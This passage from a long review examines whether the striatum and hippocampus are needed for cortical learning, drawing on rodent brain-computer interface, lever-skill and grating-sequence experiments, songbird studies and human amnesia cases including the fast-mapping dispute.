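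Koralek and colleagues (2012) trained rodents to control the pitch of a tone using the activity of cells in the primary motor cortex, without moving. As the animals learned, activity in the motor cortex became more coordinated with activity in the dorsolateral striatum, which receives much of its input from the motor cortex. Connections from the cortex to the striatum need NMDA receptors in order to strengthen, and mice that lacked these receptors in the striatum failed to learn the task. Plasticity in the cortex was therefore not enough, although a lasting genetic change could also have disturbed the striatum in other ways.

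Learning may also require plasticity in the cortex. In *Role of motor cortex NMDA receptors in learning-dependent synaptic plasticity*, Hasan, Hernández-González and colleagues (2013) found that removing an essential part of the NMDA receptor from the primary motor cortex of mice impaired associative learning.

#### The same dependence in visual cortex

Neely, Koralek and colleagues (2018) moved the interface to the rat's primary visual cortex, an area few people associate with voluntary action (*Volitional Modulation of Primary Visual Cortex Activity Requires the Basal Ganglia*). Each day they chose two pairs of cells in layer 5. Firing in the first pair moved a tone towards the rewarded pitch, and firing in the second moved it away. The rat had 30 seconds to reach the rewarded pitch. Before each session, they reset the difficulty so that a rat would succeed on about 30% of trials by chance.

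Nine rats raised their success rate from 39.6% of trials in their first three sessions to 67.2% in their last three. Rats also learned in total darkness, so they did not need visual input to drive the cells. When the team replayed earlier tones and rewards regardless of what the cells did, the cells' firing changed only 40% as much as when their firing controlled the tone. Hearing the tones and expecting a reward therefore could not fully explain the activity.

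The team then used light to silence the dorsomedial striatum in mice during a random half of the trials. This region receives axons from the visual cortex. One control group had a harmless protein in place of the light-sensitive one. In another, the light silenced the dorsolateral striatum, which receives little input from the visual cortex.

| Group (four mice each) | Success in first three sessions | Success in last three sessions | Success after the light was left off |
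|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless protein | 39.7% | 69.7% | – |
| Dorsomedial striatum silenced | 29.3% | 33.3% | 62.1% |
| Dorsolateral striatum silenced | 52.3% | 77.0% | – |

Mice still learned with the dorsolateral striatum silenced, so the light itself and a general disturbance of the striatum probably don't explain the dorsomedial group's failure. However, the groups were small, and the dorsolateral group performed much better than the dorsomedial group at the start.

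In a further test, the mice first learned the day's task with the light off. When the dorsomedial striatum was then silenced on every trial, their success rate was 64.4%, compared with 59.6% before. Silencing also had no effect on firing rates in the visual cortex. Both results count against a supply role, in which the striatum would only keep the cortical cells active enough to do the task, and fit a teaching role better.

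It is puzzling that the mice barely improved in seven days of training, because they had a working striatum on half of the trials. That should have amounted to about three and a half days of normal practice. They did no better on those trials than on the others, yet they later learned within five days when the light stayed off. Perhaps the trials with a silenced striatum undid what the mice gained on the rest, but the experiment did not test this.

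Learning this task requires some signal about the outcome, because the team assigned the cells arbitrarily and the activity at a synapse doesn't indicate whether its cell should fire more or less. A Hebbian rule that used only this activity would treat both pairs alike. The animal has to find the difference by trying patterns and hearing or tasting the result, which is the kind of learning that Doya assigned to the basal ganglia.

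It is less clear how the striatum influences the visual cortex. Neely and colleagues know of no direct projection from the basal ganglia to the thalamic nuclei that serve the primary visual cortex. They suggest that the basal ganglia may train a frontal area, such as the cingulate cortex, which then changes the activity of visual cells. Another possible route is through the superior colliculus in the midbrain. In either case, the lasting change could lie outside the visual cortex, so the experiment provides little evidence about the learning rule at visual synapses.

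### Ordinary skills without a striatum

Damage to the striatum can also prevent animals from improving at ordinary movements they can already make. *A Novel Form of Memory for Auditory Fear Conditioning* includes a test in which mice that had lost about 90% of their striatal neurons had to balance on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. In the first session they stayed on about as long as normal mice, but over the following sessions they did not improve at all, while normal mice improved steadily.

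*Coupling between motor cortex and striatum increases during sleep* reports that blocking NMDA receptors in the striatum between practice sessions disrupted learning in rats practising reaching for food. The block is unlikely to have disturbed the movement directly, because it took place between sessions. The striatum therefore seems to keep contributing to learning after practice ends.

### A motor cortex that teaches and then becomes unnecessary

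In the interface experiments, the cortex must produce the learned output because the computer reads only cortical activity. Most skills do not require this. Rat experiments from Bence Ölveczky's laboratory suggest that the cortex can help other structures learn a skill and then play no part in performing it.

The rats had to press a lever twice, with 700 milliseconds between the presses. After a failed attempt, they had to leave the lever alone for 1.2 seconds. Over about a month, each rat developed its own elaborate routine of movements that filled the interval, and repeated it with little variation. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky had assumed, like nearly all other scientists, that such learned movements originate in the motor cortex.

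For *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats. On the first day back in training, the rats performed their individual routines as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn the task. Ölveczky's (2015) summary of the results compares 11 of these rats with 15 intact ones.

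The learned routine does depend on the striatum. In *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills*, Dhawale and colleagues (2021) damaged the dorsolateral striatum, the sensorimotor part of the basal ganglia, in trained rats. The rats still pressed the lever, but they lost their individual routines and went back to the simple presses that all the rats had used early in training.

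#### Separating the inputs from cortex and thalamus

These results did not show how the motor cortex contributes to learning or where the rest of the brain stores the skill. The dorsolateral striatum receives input from both the cortex and the thalamus, and Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, blocked each input separately. They used viruses to put a toxin into only the cells that project to the dorsolateral striatum, which stopped those cells from releasing neurotransmitter. They counted a rat as having learned if its average interval was within 10% of the target and the standard deviation was less than a quarter of the average.

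| What was damaged or silenced | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole motor cortex | No learning | Skill intact |
| Motor cortex cells that project to the dorsolateral striatum | No learning | Skill intact |
| Dorsolateral striatum | No learning | Skill lost |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Slow start, then normal | Skill intact |
| Touch cortex | Normal learning | Not tested |
| Thalamic cells that project to the dorsolateral striatum | Not tested | Skill lost, and no relearning |

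Normal rats needed about 18,600 trials on average to reach the criterion. None of the rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum or silenced motor cortex cells reached it within 30,000 trials, and those that Wolff and colleagues trained for longer still had not reached it after 60,000. Rats did learn normally without the touch cortex, the other main cortical source of input to the dorsolateral striatum, so the striatum does not need every cortical input for this task.

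Wolff and colleagues also injected trained rats with ZIP, a drug that appears to reverse the strengthening of excitatory synapses. Injections into the dorsolateral striatum returned performance to roughly the level of early training, while injections into the motor cortex or dorsomedial striatum did not. The rats later relearned the task, so the drug had not destroyed the circuit. Researchers still debate how ZIP works, but the result suggests that excitatory synapses in the dorsolateral striatum store part of the skill. Since trained rats don't need input from the motor cortex, Wolff and colleagues propose that the important synapses are those from the thalamus.

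The silenced motor cortex cells also branch to the spinal cord, thalamus and pons, so the motor cortex may have helped learning partly through targets other than the striatum. The silenced thalamic cells also branch to the motor and touch cortex. Their branches to the motor cortex are a less likely explanation for the loss of the skill, because trained rats performed normally without a motor cortex.

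In this task, the cortex seems to teach the striatum, whereas in most theories of the loop the basal ganglia teach the cortex. The experiments do not show whether input from the motor cortex specifies which thalamic connections should strengthen or only excites striatal cells enough for any of their active connections to strengthen. Wolff and colleagues allow for both possibilities when they write that the motor cortex guides "or, otherwise," enables plasticity. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to silence the motor cortex cells and artificially excite their striatal targets during training.

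It is also unclear whether the motor cortex itself has to learn anything. It may learn an early version of the skill that the striatum later replaces, or it may contribute without lasting change. Someone who studied only the motor cortex of an expert rat could find that it works well but shows little trace of the skill it helped the rat learn.

#### Skills that stay dependent on cortex

The skill does not always become independent of the motor cortex. Mizes (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Rats that always performed the same sequence could still perform it without their motor cortex, but rats that also had to use the same presses in other orders could not transfer the practised sequence to structures below the cortex. Mizes's network model offers an explanation. If "left, centre" is always followed by "right", a subcortical circuit can learn to produce each press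 from the ones before it. If it is sometimes followed by "left", the previous presses no longer determine the next one, and the circuit needs other information.

*Dissociating the contributions of sensorimotor striatum* reports that striatal lesions slowed rats' movements both when they followed visual cues and when they performed an automatic sequence, but disrupted the order of the presses only in the automatic sequence. The striatum therefore seems to hold the order of a highly practised sequence, while other structures can provide the order when cues are available.

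Some practised movements stop as soon as the motor cortex stops working. Neuroscience News' *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* (2016) describes mice that had learned to reach for food. When researchers switched off the motor cortex mid-reach, the mice paused, then continued successfully when activity returned. The published reviews of the paper, *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, contrast its findings with those of Kawai and colleagues.

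The difference has two plausible explanations. One is that reaching for food demands dexterity, which Kawai and colleagues deliberately did not require in their task. The other is that the mice lost cortical activity suddenly. Ölveczky's rats also failed at the lever task when a drug suddenly shut off the motor cortex. If mice could still reach skilfully some days after a permanent lesion, that would favour the second explanation.

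### Changing the song before changing the song pathway

Songbirds show more clearly how a loop through the basal ganglia can train another circuit. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, but many researchers compare some of their forebrain areas to it. One pathway, the motor pathway, runs through these areas to the brainstem and produces the song. A second runs through the basal ganglia and thalamus to an area called LMAN, which projects to the motor pathway. According to *Neurogenomic insights into the behavioral and vocal development of the zebra finch*, young males need the second pathway to learn their song, but adults can sing a song they already know without it.

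Young songbirds learn to sing by trial and error, so they have to vary their songs. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) found in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* that shutting off LMAN with drugs made the songs of young zebra finches much less variable, and that this effect was quick and reversible. The cells that project from LMAN to the motor pathway also fired very differently from one performance to the next.

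Andalman and Fee (2009) showed that the loop contributes more than random variation. They played an unpleasant burst of noise when a bird sang part of its song at the wrong pitch, and within hours the bird shifted its pitch to avoid the noise. When they then shut off LMAN, the pitch immediately moved back towards its old value. By the next day, the motor pathway had incorporated the earlier shift.

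Suppose a bird normally sings a note at 600 hertz and has learned to sing it at 610. If the loop provides the whole 10-hertz shift, shutting it off returns the note to 600. A day later, the motor pathway produces 610 by itself, and the loop can shift the pitch further. The connections in the motor pathway could follow a Hebbian rule throughout, because the loop has already moved the pathway's activity in the right direction. In Wang and Halassa's theory, the mammalian basal ganglia help train the cortex in a similar way.

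The songbird's basal ganglia loop is one of the best examples of a teaching role. Its teaching signal is itself learned, because the loop must learn which variations were followed by noise before it can bias the song. Dopamine is probably involved, as it is in reward learning in mammals. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that Bengalese finches with depleted dopamine had trouble correcting their songs when headphones altered the pitch they heard. The birds received no food or punishment, so the error had to come from their own evaluation of what they heard.

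In the song experiment, the loop learned before the motor pathway did, but the motor pathway might have learned from the noise by a separate route. The most direct test would be to impose an artificial bias through LMAN in a bird whose basal ganglia no longer work. If the motor pathway then learned the new pitch, the bias alone would be enough to teach it.

### Practised skills when the output is blocked

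The results of surgery for Parkinson's disease seem to contradict the idea that the basal ganglia control learned movements. Surgeons destroy part of the internal globus pallidus, an output nucleus of the basal ganglia, or the part of the thalamus that it inhibits. Marsden and Obeso pointed out in 1994 that these operations relieve symptoms without the severe loss of movement that most theories predict. They called this the paradox of stereotaxic surgery, after the technique surgeons use to reach the target.

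Desmurget and Turner (2010) tested practised skills more directly by using a drug to shut down the internal globus pallidus in monkeys that had long practised a sequence of arm movements. The movements became slower and smaller, but the practised sequence kept its advantage over unfamiliar ones. This counts against the idea that the basal ganglia store such sequences or have to release each step. *The Cognitive Role of the Globus Pallidus interna; Insights from Disease States* describes a role that fits the result better, in which the nucleus scales a movement according to its goal.

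The conflict with the rat experiments arises partly because the procedures affect the circuit differently. The output nuclei inhibit the thalamus, so destroying one of them removes a source of inhibition. Damage to the striatum leaves that inhibition in place but removes the signals that control it. An animal that has lost an output nucleus lacks selective control, but its thalamus can still excite the cortex, whereas an animal with striatal damage may be unable to release the right movement at the right time. In patients with Parkinson's disease, the output is also abnormal before surgery, and removing it may be better than leaving it to cause disruption.

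The movements differed as well. Monkeys can already reach in many directions, so the practised task mainly required them to put familiar movements in order, whereas each rat learned a new routine of its own. Wolff and colleagues note that in rats running on a treadmill, damage to the dorsolateral striatum affected their speed but left the running itself intact. *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills*, a Neuroscience News article, describes the basal ganglia as essential for learned movements and "a mere observer" of innate ones. The article reports on *Differential kinematic coding in sensorimotor striatum across species-typical and learned behaviors* (Hardcastle, Marshall and colleagues, 2023).

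Very brief changes in basal ganglia output can nevertheless have large effects. In *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) altered activity in another output nucleus, the substantia nigra pars reticulata, while mice reached for food. A 12.5-millisecond pause was enough to abort the movement, and a burst of the same length made it faster and changed its path. These results show that the nucleus can influence a skilled movement as it happens, but not that the movement depends on it, because a mistimed signal can disrupt a circuit that would work without any signal.

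This evidence is compatible with a role for the striatum in learning, because the patients and monkeys had acquired their skills before the procedure. *Learning fast accurate movements requires intact frontostriatal circuits* (Shabbott, Ravindran and colleagues, 2013) examined learning itself in people with a disorder of the basal ganglia. These patients often move poorly from the start, so the researchers used normal variation in initial performance to estimate how much each person should improve. The patients improved less than their initial performance predicted. This supports the animal results, though diseases of the basal ganglia rarely damage only one structure.

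### Touch without the barrel cortex

Learning to perceive may differ from learning to act. Hong and colleagues (2018) trained mice to detect an object with their whiskers and press a lever for water. Removing the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, disrupted performance at first, but the mice recovered by the next session. Mice that lost the barrel cortex before training learned the task normally.

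Other whisker tasks give mixed results:

- *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* reports that eight mice with barrel cortex lesions could still step over obstacles in the dark almost as well as before.
- In *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex Following Lesions*, rats felt for a platform across a gap with the affected whiskers. A week after the lesion, the widest gap they would cross was 3–4 centimetres narrower.
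- *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* reports that mice needed an intact barrel cortex to distinguish openings of different widths normally and to learn at the usual speed. As they learned, cells that preferred particular widths appeared in the area.
- *Activity in Barrel Cortex Related to Trace Eyeblink Conditioning* describes animals that learned to blink after a touch to one whisker. Some activity in the barrel cortex was necessary for learning the response but not for retaining it, and other activity that changed with learning was not necessary at all.

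An animal can evidently use structures outside the cortex to learn that a touch means water, while finer distinctions depend more on the cortex. The thalamus and midbrain also receive touch signals, and the animal could link these to an action through the striatum. Changes in cortical cells during a detection task are therefore weak evidence that the task depends on those changes.

### Whether perceptual learning needs the striatum

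The evidence that the striatum contributes to learning is strongest when an animal has to discover what to do from the outcomes of its actions. Interfering with the basal ganglia or their output impairs learning to control an interface and learning new motor skills, and interfering with the equivalent circuit in birds impairs learning song. Once learned, interface control and adult song can continue without these circuits. The rats' lever routine is different because the striatum also seems to store it.

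Perceptual learning does not fit this description well. An animal can get better at telling two textures apart just by seeing them, as Zhong and colleagues found in mice that ran past textured walls without reward. The mice did not have to select an action, and the useful change was in how their visual cells responded. The interface experiment by Neely and colleagues shows that primary visual cortex can depend on the striatum when a particular pattern of firing earns a reward, but it does not show that the area needs the striatum to learn what the world looks like.

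On current evidence, cortex can probably learn from sensory experience without a teaching signal from the striatum, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Existing methods would allow an experimenter to silence the dorsomedial striatum while mice run past unrewarded textures, then restore it and train the mice to respond to one of the textures. If they learned as quickly as mice given the same visual experience with the striatum active, and their visual cells had become equally selective, the striatum would not be necessary for this kind of perceptual learning. Restoring the striatum before training matters because mice without it might see the difference between the textures but be unable to learn how to respond to it.

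## What cortex learns without the hippocampus

Zhong and colleagues' mice learned to distinguish textures without reward, but they had a working hippocampus, which may have helped. Mark Bear's laboratory at MIT has tested its contribution more directly, first by studying what the primary visual cortex of intact mice learns from repeated images, then by examining mice that had lost much of the hippocampus.

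### A sequence of gratings in the visual cortex

The simplest of these tasks uses a single grating whose black and white stripes keep swapping places. Over several days of viewing, the electrical response to the grating in layer 4 of the primary visual cortex grows, then levels off around the fourth or fifth day. Gavornik and Bear explain in *Higher brain functions served by the lowly rodent primary visual cortex* (2014) that a grating turned by 45 degrees still evokes the original, smaller response, so the change is specific to the familiar pattern.

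Gavornik and Bear then tested whether the same area could learn a sequence. They showed mice four gratings at different angles, A, B, C and D, for 150 milliseconds each, followed by 1.5 seconds of grey. According to MIT News' *New respect for primary visual cortex*, the mice saw this sequence 200 times a day for four days, while control mice saw the gratings in random order. On the fifth day, the trained sequence evoked a larger response than the same gratings shown in reverse order, or in the trained order but for 300 milliseconds each.

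The visual cortex also responded when a grey screen replaced B. The currents across its layers looked almost the same as when B appeared, and Bear concluded that the recordings reflected what the animal expected to see. The recordings are better evidence that the cortex expected something at that moment than that it expected B, because they sum the activity of many cells, and cells that prefer different angles lie intermingled in the mouse's visual cortex. Knudstrup, Martinez and Gavornik (2024), in *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations*, tracked activity in layers 2 and 3 during sequence learning. They too found extra activity when an expected grating was missing, but no significant error response when a different grating replaced it.

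#### Why Gavornik and Bear placed the change in the cortex

Gavornik and Bear had two reasons to think that activity in the visual cortex reflected learning there rather than elsewhere. The first was that a sequence a mouse had learned through one eye did not seem familiar through the other. Signals from the two eyes converge on single cells in the primary visual cortex, and there is no evidence that higher areas keep them apart, so a higher area could not easily send back a memory tied to one eye. This does not rule out learning in the visual thalamus, where the signals from the two eyes are still separate.

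The second reason came from experiments with drugs. Scopolamine blocks muscarinic receptors, one family of receptors for the chemical messenger acetylcholine. When Gavornik injected it into the visual cortex, the treated region did not learn the sequence. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic strengthening require, had no effect on learning.

The scopolamine result shows that acetylcholine must act in the visual cortex during training. This makes a purely thalamic explanation unlikely, but it does not prove that the crucial connections are at the injection site, because the drug could also have changed the signals the visual cortex sends to other areas.

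*Study probing visual memory and amblyopia unveils many-layered mystery* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2019) describes a later experiment on single gratings. Ming-fai Fong and colleagues removed NMDA receptors from the excitatory cells of layer 4, where they expected the learning to happen. The response to a familiar grating still grew, although earlier work had shown that this growth needs NMDA receptors somewhere in the visual cortex. Samuel Cooke, a senior author, concluded that a change seen in one place can reflect plasticity elsewhere.

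### The same tasks after hippocampal damage

Finnie, Komorowski and Bear (2021) used a chemical to destroy large parts of the hippocampus in mice, then tested whether the mice could learn a single grating and a sequence of gratings. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Brain's "memory center" is needed to recognize image sequences, but not single sights* (2021) reports that these mice learned the single grating as well as intact mice did, by both electrical and behavioural measures, but did not learn the sequence. Their response to the sequence did not grow, did not differ between the trained order and the reverse or between the trained speed and a slower one, and did not fill in a missing grating.

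| | Single grating | Sequence of four gratings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning carries over to the other eye | No | No |
| Effect of blocking NMDA receptors | Disrupts learning | None |
| Receptors for acetylcholine | – | Necessary |
| Effect of hippocampal damage | None | Prevents learning |

Bear and Finnie describe this as a division of labour, in which the cortex stores images and the hippocampus helps it store their order. But in the mice with hippocampal damage, even the individual gratings in the sequence seemed unfamiliar, although these mice can learn a grating shown by itself. The hippocampus therefore does more than order four images the cortex has already learned. Brief, constantly changing images may not engage the mechanism that learns single gratings, which would also explain why intact mice can learn the sequence with their NMDA receptors blocked.

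The normal learning of single gratings is evidence against the idea that the hippocampus simply supplies the visual cortex with excitation, because losing that excitation should have impaired both tasks. But permanent damage also gives the brain time to adapt. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026) argues that the visual cortex and hippocampus normally work in series for some kinds of vision, and that each can compensate for permanent loss of the other. Intact mice might therefore use the hippocampus for single gratings too, even though mice with permanent damage can learn them without it.

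#### How a cortical memory can need the hippocampus

The drug and lesion results are compatible if cortical connections store the sequence but need a signal from elsewhere to change. In the earlier notation, the rule is then Δ*w* = F(*x*, *y*, *m*), where *m* depends on the hippocampus. Bear next asked whether *m* involves acetylcholine, released by a circuit that links the hippocampus to the visual cortex.

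Acetylcholine can drive learning in the visual cortex in at least one other task, which Gavornik and Bear describe in their review. Thirsty rats wore goggles that flashed light into one eye. After a flash to the left eye, water came after a certain number of licks, and after a flash to the right eye, it took twice as many. At first, cells in the visual cortex responded only during the 0.4-second flash. After several days of training, they stayed active until the water was due. When the researchers then destroyed the acetylcholine inputs to the visual cortex, the cells continued to signal the old interval but could not learn a new one.

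The team then replaced the missing signal in slices of mouse visual cortex. They gave an electrical pulse and, after a fixed delay, a brief dose of a drug that mimics acetylcholine. Eventually the pulse alone evoked activity that lasted about as long as the delay. The timing of the drug determined what the tissue learned, which is good evidence that acetylcholine has a teaching role.

Acetylcholine probably cannot carry information to the cortex about which grating follows which. The axons that release it in the visual cortex come from the basal forebrain, a region beneath the cortex. Yogesh and Keller (2024), in *Cholinergic input to mouse visual cortex signals a movement state*, found that in mice these axons carry a two-valued signal for whether the animal is moving. A signal this coarse could permit connections to change or mark when they should, but the cortex would have to learn the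 order from its own activity.

Alternatively, the hippocampus may do some of the computing by learning the sequence itself and sending the visual cortex a prediction of the next grating. Triggering acetylcholine release at the normal times in mice with hippocampal damage could distinguish these possibilities. If the mice then learned the sequence, the hippocampus would be needed only to time the release.

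Alternatively, the cortex may learn the sequence but be unable to express it without the hippocampus. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (2022) takes the lesion result to mean that the cortex needs the hippocampus to begin changing. But mice that lose the hippocampus before training also lack it during the test, so the result could also mean that the hippocampus helps produce the response each time the sequence appears. Damaging the hippocampus only after training would show whether the learned response survives without it.

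Liu and Buonomano's slices learned an interval without any such signal, but their task had only two events, not a chain of four gratings. The light also drove the chosen cells directly, thousands of times, whereas the mice saw their sequence only 800 times and had to learn it through ordinary vision.

The cortex may learn some visual sequences without the hippocampus. Gavornik and Bear describe an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a spot move across a screen. Afterwards, a flash at just the starting point set off activity in the visual cortex that followed the spot's path. Here, blocking NMDA receptors in the visual cortex did prevent learning. Stronger connections between neighbouring groups of cells could store the path because a moving spot activates them in turn, whereas four gratings shown in the same place have no such spatial order.

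### Adults who lose the hippocampus

The best-known evidence from people comes from H.M., a patient whose hippocampus surgeons removed to relieve epileptic seizures. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he remembered his life before the operation but could not form new memories of meeting someone or doing something. He still got better at motor tasks with practice, though he did not remember practising. This improvement is weak evidence about the cortex, because motor skills can also depend on the striatum and cerebellum.

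Knowledge of facts and words is a better test. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, review the case of P.S., whose hippocampus was damaged by lack of oxygen at age 40. Her vocabulary and general knowledge were close to normal for things she could have learned before the injury. She did much worse on words that had entered the language and people who had become famous since then. Her cortex could evidently keep and use old knowledge but had trouble adding to it.

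According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the cortex can learn slowly without the hippocampus, so people with amnesia should learn new words and famous names that recur in everyday life for years, mixed with familiar ones. Gaskell (2024), in *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words*, concludes that amnesia severely disrupts word learning even when patients encounter the material repeatedly over a long period, which fits poorly with the theory. However, few adults have damage confined to the hippocampus, and injury to the surrounding cortex could also impair such learning.

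### Children who grow up without a normal hippocampus

People whose hippocampus was damaged early in life show a different pattern. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with such damage from birth or childhood. They had great difficulty remembering events, but Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025) note in *Slowly learned but not forgotten* that their intelligence, literacy and general knowledge had developed normally. The condition is now called developmental amnesia.

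A later study of 18 patients found the same contrast. Elward and Vargha-Khadem report that the patients' average IQ was 95, within the normal range, but their average score on a memory scale was 61, compared with 108 for matched controls. The patients also did well on tests of vocabulary and of associations between words and pictures. Most had been injured as newborns, so they must have acquired almost all of this knowledge after the damage.

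One much-studied patient, Jon, regularly travelled to the researchers' laboratory in London through an underground station with a lift. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, because he always did. He had forgotten the climb but knew what usually happened, as one would expect if the cortex can learn regularities without retaining the episodes they came from.

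#### Slow to learn and slow to forget

Patients with developmental amnesia learn much more slowly in the laboratory than their general knowledge would suggest. In one experiment, controls needed three rounds to learn a set of unfamiliar facts reliably, while Jon could recall only half of his after six. In another, three patients heard and read short texts six times. They could recall about 35% of the information by the third round and then stopped improving.

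They forget slowly, however. Twelve weeks after his first session, Jon recalled 17% of the facts from it, and the controls recalled 20%. For the second session, the figures were 33% and 41%. The gap had narrowed because the controls had forgotten more, not because Jon had learned more in the meantime. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that the controls' early lead came partly from remembering the lessons themselves, and that it shrank as those memories faded.

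Pauly-Takacs and Moulin followed a boy called C.J. for longer. Brain tumours and their treatment had damaged his hippocampus and other parts of his brain when he was 11. At 15, he learned the meanings of 12 abbreviations over three weekly sessions, needing far more repetition than his 11-year-old sister. Five years later he still knew nine of them, while she knew three. C.J. seldom knew where he had learned them. He said, for instance, that he had known one for years from a quiz show.

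C.J.'s cortex probably doesn't store facts more durably than his sister's. He got more practice because he took longer to learn, and in each session the researchers stopped teaching an abbreviation once a child could recall it. Some of the abbreviations, such as VAT and SMS, also come up in daily life. But he learned arbitrary facts and kept them for years, though he could rarely say where he had learned them.

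#### How much hippocampus was left

These cases would be stronger evidence about the cortex if the patients had no hippocampus. In Vargha-Khadem's three original patients, the hippocampus was 43% to 61% of its normal volume. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (2020) cites a suggestion that nearly all the neurons have died once about 40% of the volume is lost. At least in Jon's case, though, the remaining tissue seems to have some function. In brain scans, his hippocampus was more active for the few events he could truly recollect than for those he merely knew had happened.

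Elward and Vargha-Khadem favour the explanation that a young brain can reorganize itself so that other structures take over more of the learning. This would explain the difference between Jon and P.S., but it would mean that developmental amnesia shows what a cortex can do after growing up with a damaged hippocampus, not what a normal cortex does by itself. Researchers have not compared the two groups on the same tests while allowing for the extent of the damage.

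### The dispute over fast mapping

In 2011, Sharon, Moscovitch and Gilboa reported a teaching method that let patients without a hippocampus learn a new name in one attempt. That should be impossible if the cortex always learns arbitrary facts slowly. They based the method on fast mapping, the process by which young children work out what a new word refers to. Adult participants saw an unfamiliar animal, such as a numbat, beside a familiar one, such as a zebra, and answered a question about the numbat's tail. Nobody told them to learn the name, but they could infer which animal it referred to.

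Participants had to choose which of three pictures matched a name, ten minutes and again a week after learning it. Four patients with hippocampal damage did worse than controls when told to remember the name, but after fast mapping their scores did not differ significantly from the controls'. If the cortex can learn an arbitrary name this quickly, complementary learning systems theory needs more than a small correction.

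Cooper, Greve and Henson (2018), in *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*, review the attempts to repeat the result:

- Smith and colleagues tested seven patients with nearly the same procedure. The patients did worse than controls with both methods, and fast mapping gave them no advantage.
- Warren and Duff tested four patients with severe amnesia and six with mild amnesia, and found no advantage in either group. Their version left out the question about the animal's features, which supporters consider important.
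- Merhav, Karni and Gilboa, from the group behind the original study, did find normal scores after fast mapping in three other patients. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the same pictures a second name five minutes later.

Supporters can argue that fast mapping is unusually sensitive to interference, so experiments with too many items will fail to detect it. Cooper and colleagues point out that interference could also create a false advantage for fast mapping. Researchers usually test fast mapping first so that participants do not realize they should memorize the names. The names they then learn by the ordinary method have to compete with the earlier ones, which may be especially hard for patients with amnesia.

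Evidence from healthy adults also counts against a separate route into the cortex. They usually remember names less well after fast mapping than after deliberate learning. In a study by Greve, Cooper and Henson, people with a larger hippocampus had better memory after both methods, which would be surprising if fast mapping bypassed it. The original experiment had only four patients, so the lack of a significant difference from controls does not show that their learning was normal.

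Cooper, Greve and Henson (2019) report in *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults* that most researchers who commented on their review shared its doubts, though some researchers still defend the effect. Given these doubts, fast mapping is poor evidence that the adult cortex can learn arbitrary names in one attempt.

### Replay in the human visual cortex

Researchers can also look for signs of the hippocampus training the cortex in healthy people. *Non-feature-specific elevated responses and feature-specific backward replay in human brain* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Participants watched dots move in four directions in a fixed order, such as right, up, left, down, for about half an hour. Then, on some trials, only the first or last direction appeared, followed by 2.4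 seconds of blank screen.

In the 18 people whose data the team analysed, the visual cortex responded during the blank at the times when the second and third directions would normally have appeared. These responses contained no detectable information about which direction was due. Like the response to a missing grating in mice, they are evidence of an expectation about timing.

The team also trained a program to recognize each direction from the signals at the back of the head. At other moments in the blank period, the program detected the four directions in reverse order, about 32 milliseconds apart instead of the 700 in the original display. Of the 24 possible orders, only this one stood out. In a second group of 18 people, a cue from the middle of the sequence did not trigger the reverse sequence.

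Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, rose about 30 milliseconds before activity in the visual cortex. He and colleagues propose that the hippocampus starts the replay. They argue that connections within the visual cortex, strengthened by watching the sequence, should reproduce it forwards and not backwards. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest local explanation, but a third structure could have activated both regions, the medial temporal lobe first. Activity in a structure as deep as the hippocampus is also hard to locate precisely from outside the head.

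The link to learning is weaker still. Participants only had to notice when some dots moved faster than usual, so the experiment did not relate replay to how well anyone learned the order. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex and hippocampus* (2023) suggests that predictions in the visual cortex are partly independent of the hippocampus. Activity in both regions anticipated later positions in a sequence, but after the task only the hippocampus continued to link them.

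Studying people with developmental amnesia could help to settle the matter. If their visual cortex still replayed the directions backwards, the replay would not require a normal hippocampus. They might instead learn the order without the replay, which would mean that the replay is not necessary for learning.

### How fast the cortex learns by itself

Without a normal hippocampus, the cortex can probably learn to recognize a repeated image within days. It can also learn many facts and words, at least if the hippocampus was damaged early in life, but it needs many repetitions to learn arbitrary facts. The mice and patients studied still had a thalamus and basal ganglia, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that the cortex learned by itself.

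Learning is faster when new material builds on what the learner already knows. Gaskell cites a study in which adults with hippocampal amnesia repeatedly described abstract shapes to a familiar partner. Over several rounds, their descriptions shrank to short labels, such as "siesta man" for a shape that looked like someone lying against a tree. They still used these labels six months to two years later. Each label combined words and ideas the patients already knew, so the result fits Kumaran and colleagues' revised theory.

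It is less clear whether the cortex can learn sequences without the hippocampus. Mice with hippocampal damage did not learn the order of four gratings after eight hundred presentations, yet children with developmental amnesia learn grammar, which depends heavily on word order. The cortex may therefore be able to learn sequences without a normal hippocampus if it has years of varied examples. Alternatively, the children's remaining hippocampal tissue may be enough, or language may rely more on the basal ganglia than a mouse's memory for gratings does. Training the damaged mice for months instead of days would show whether they just need more time to learn.

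## What computer models show

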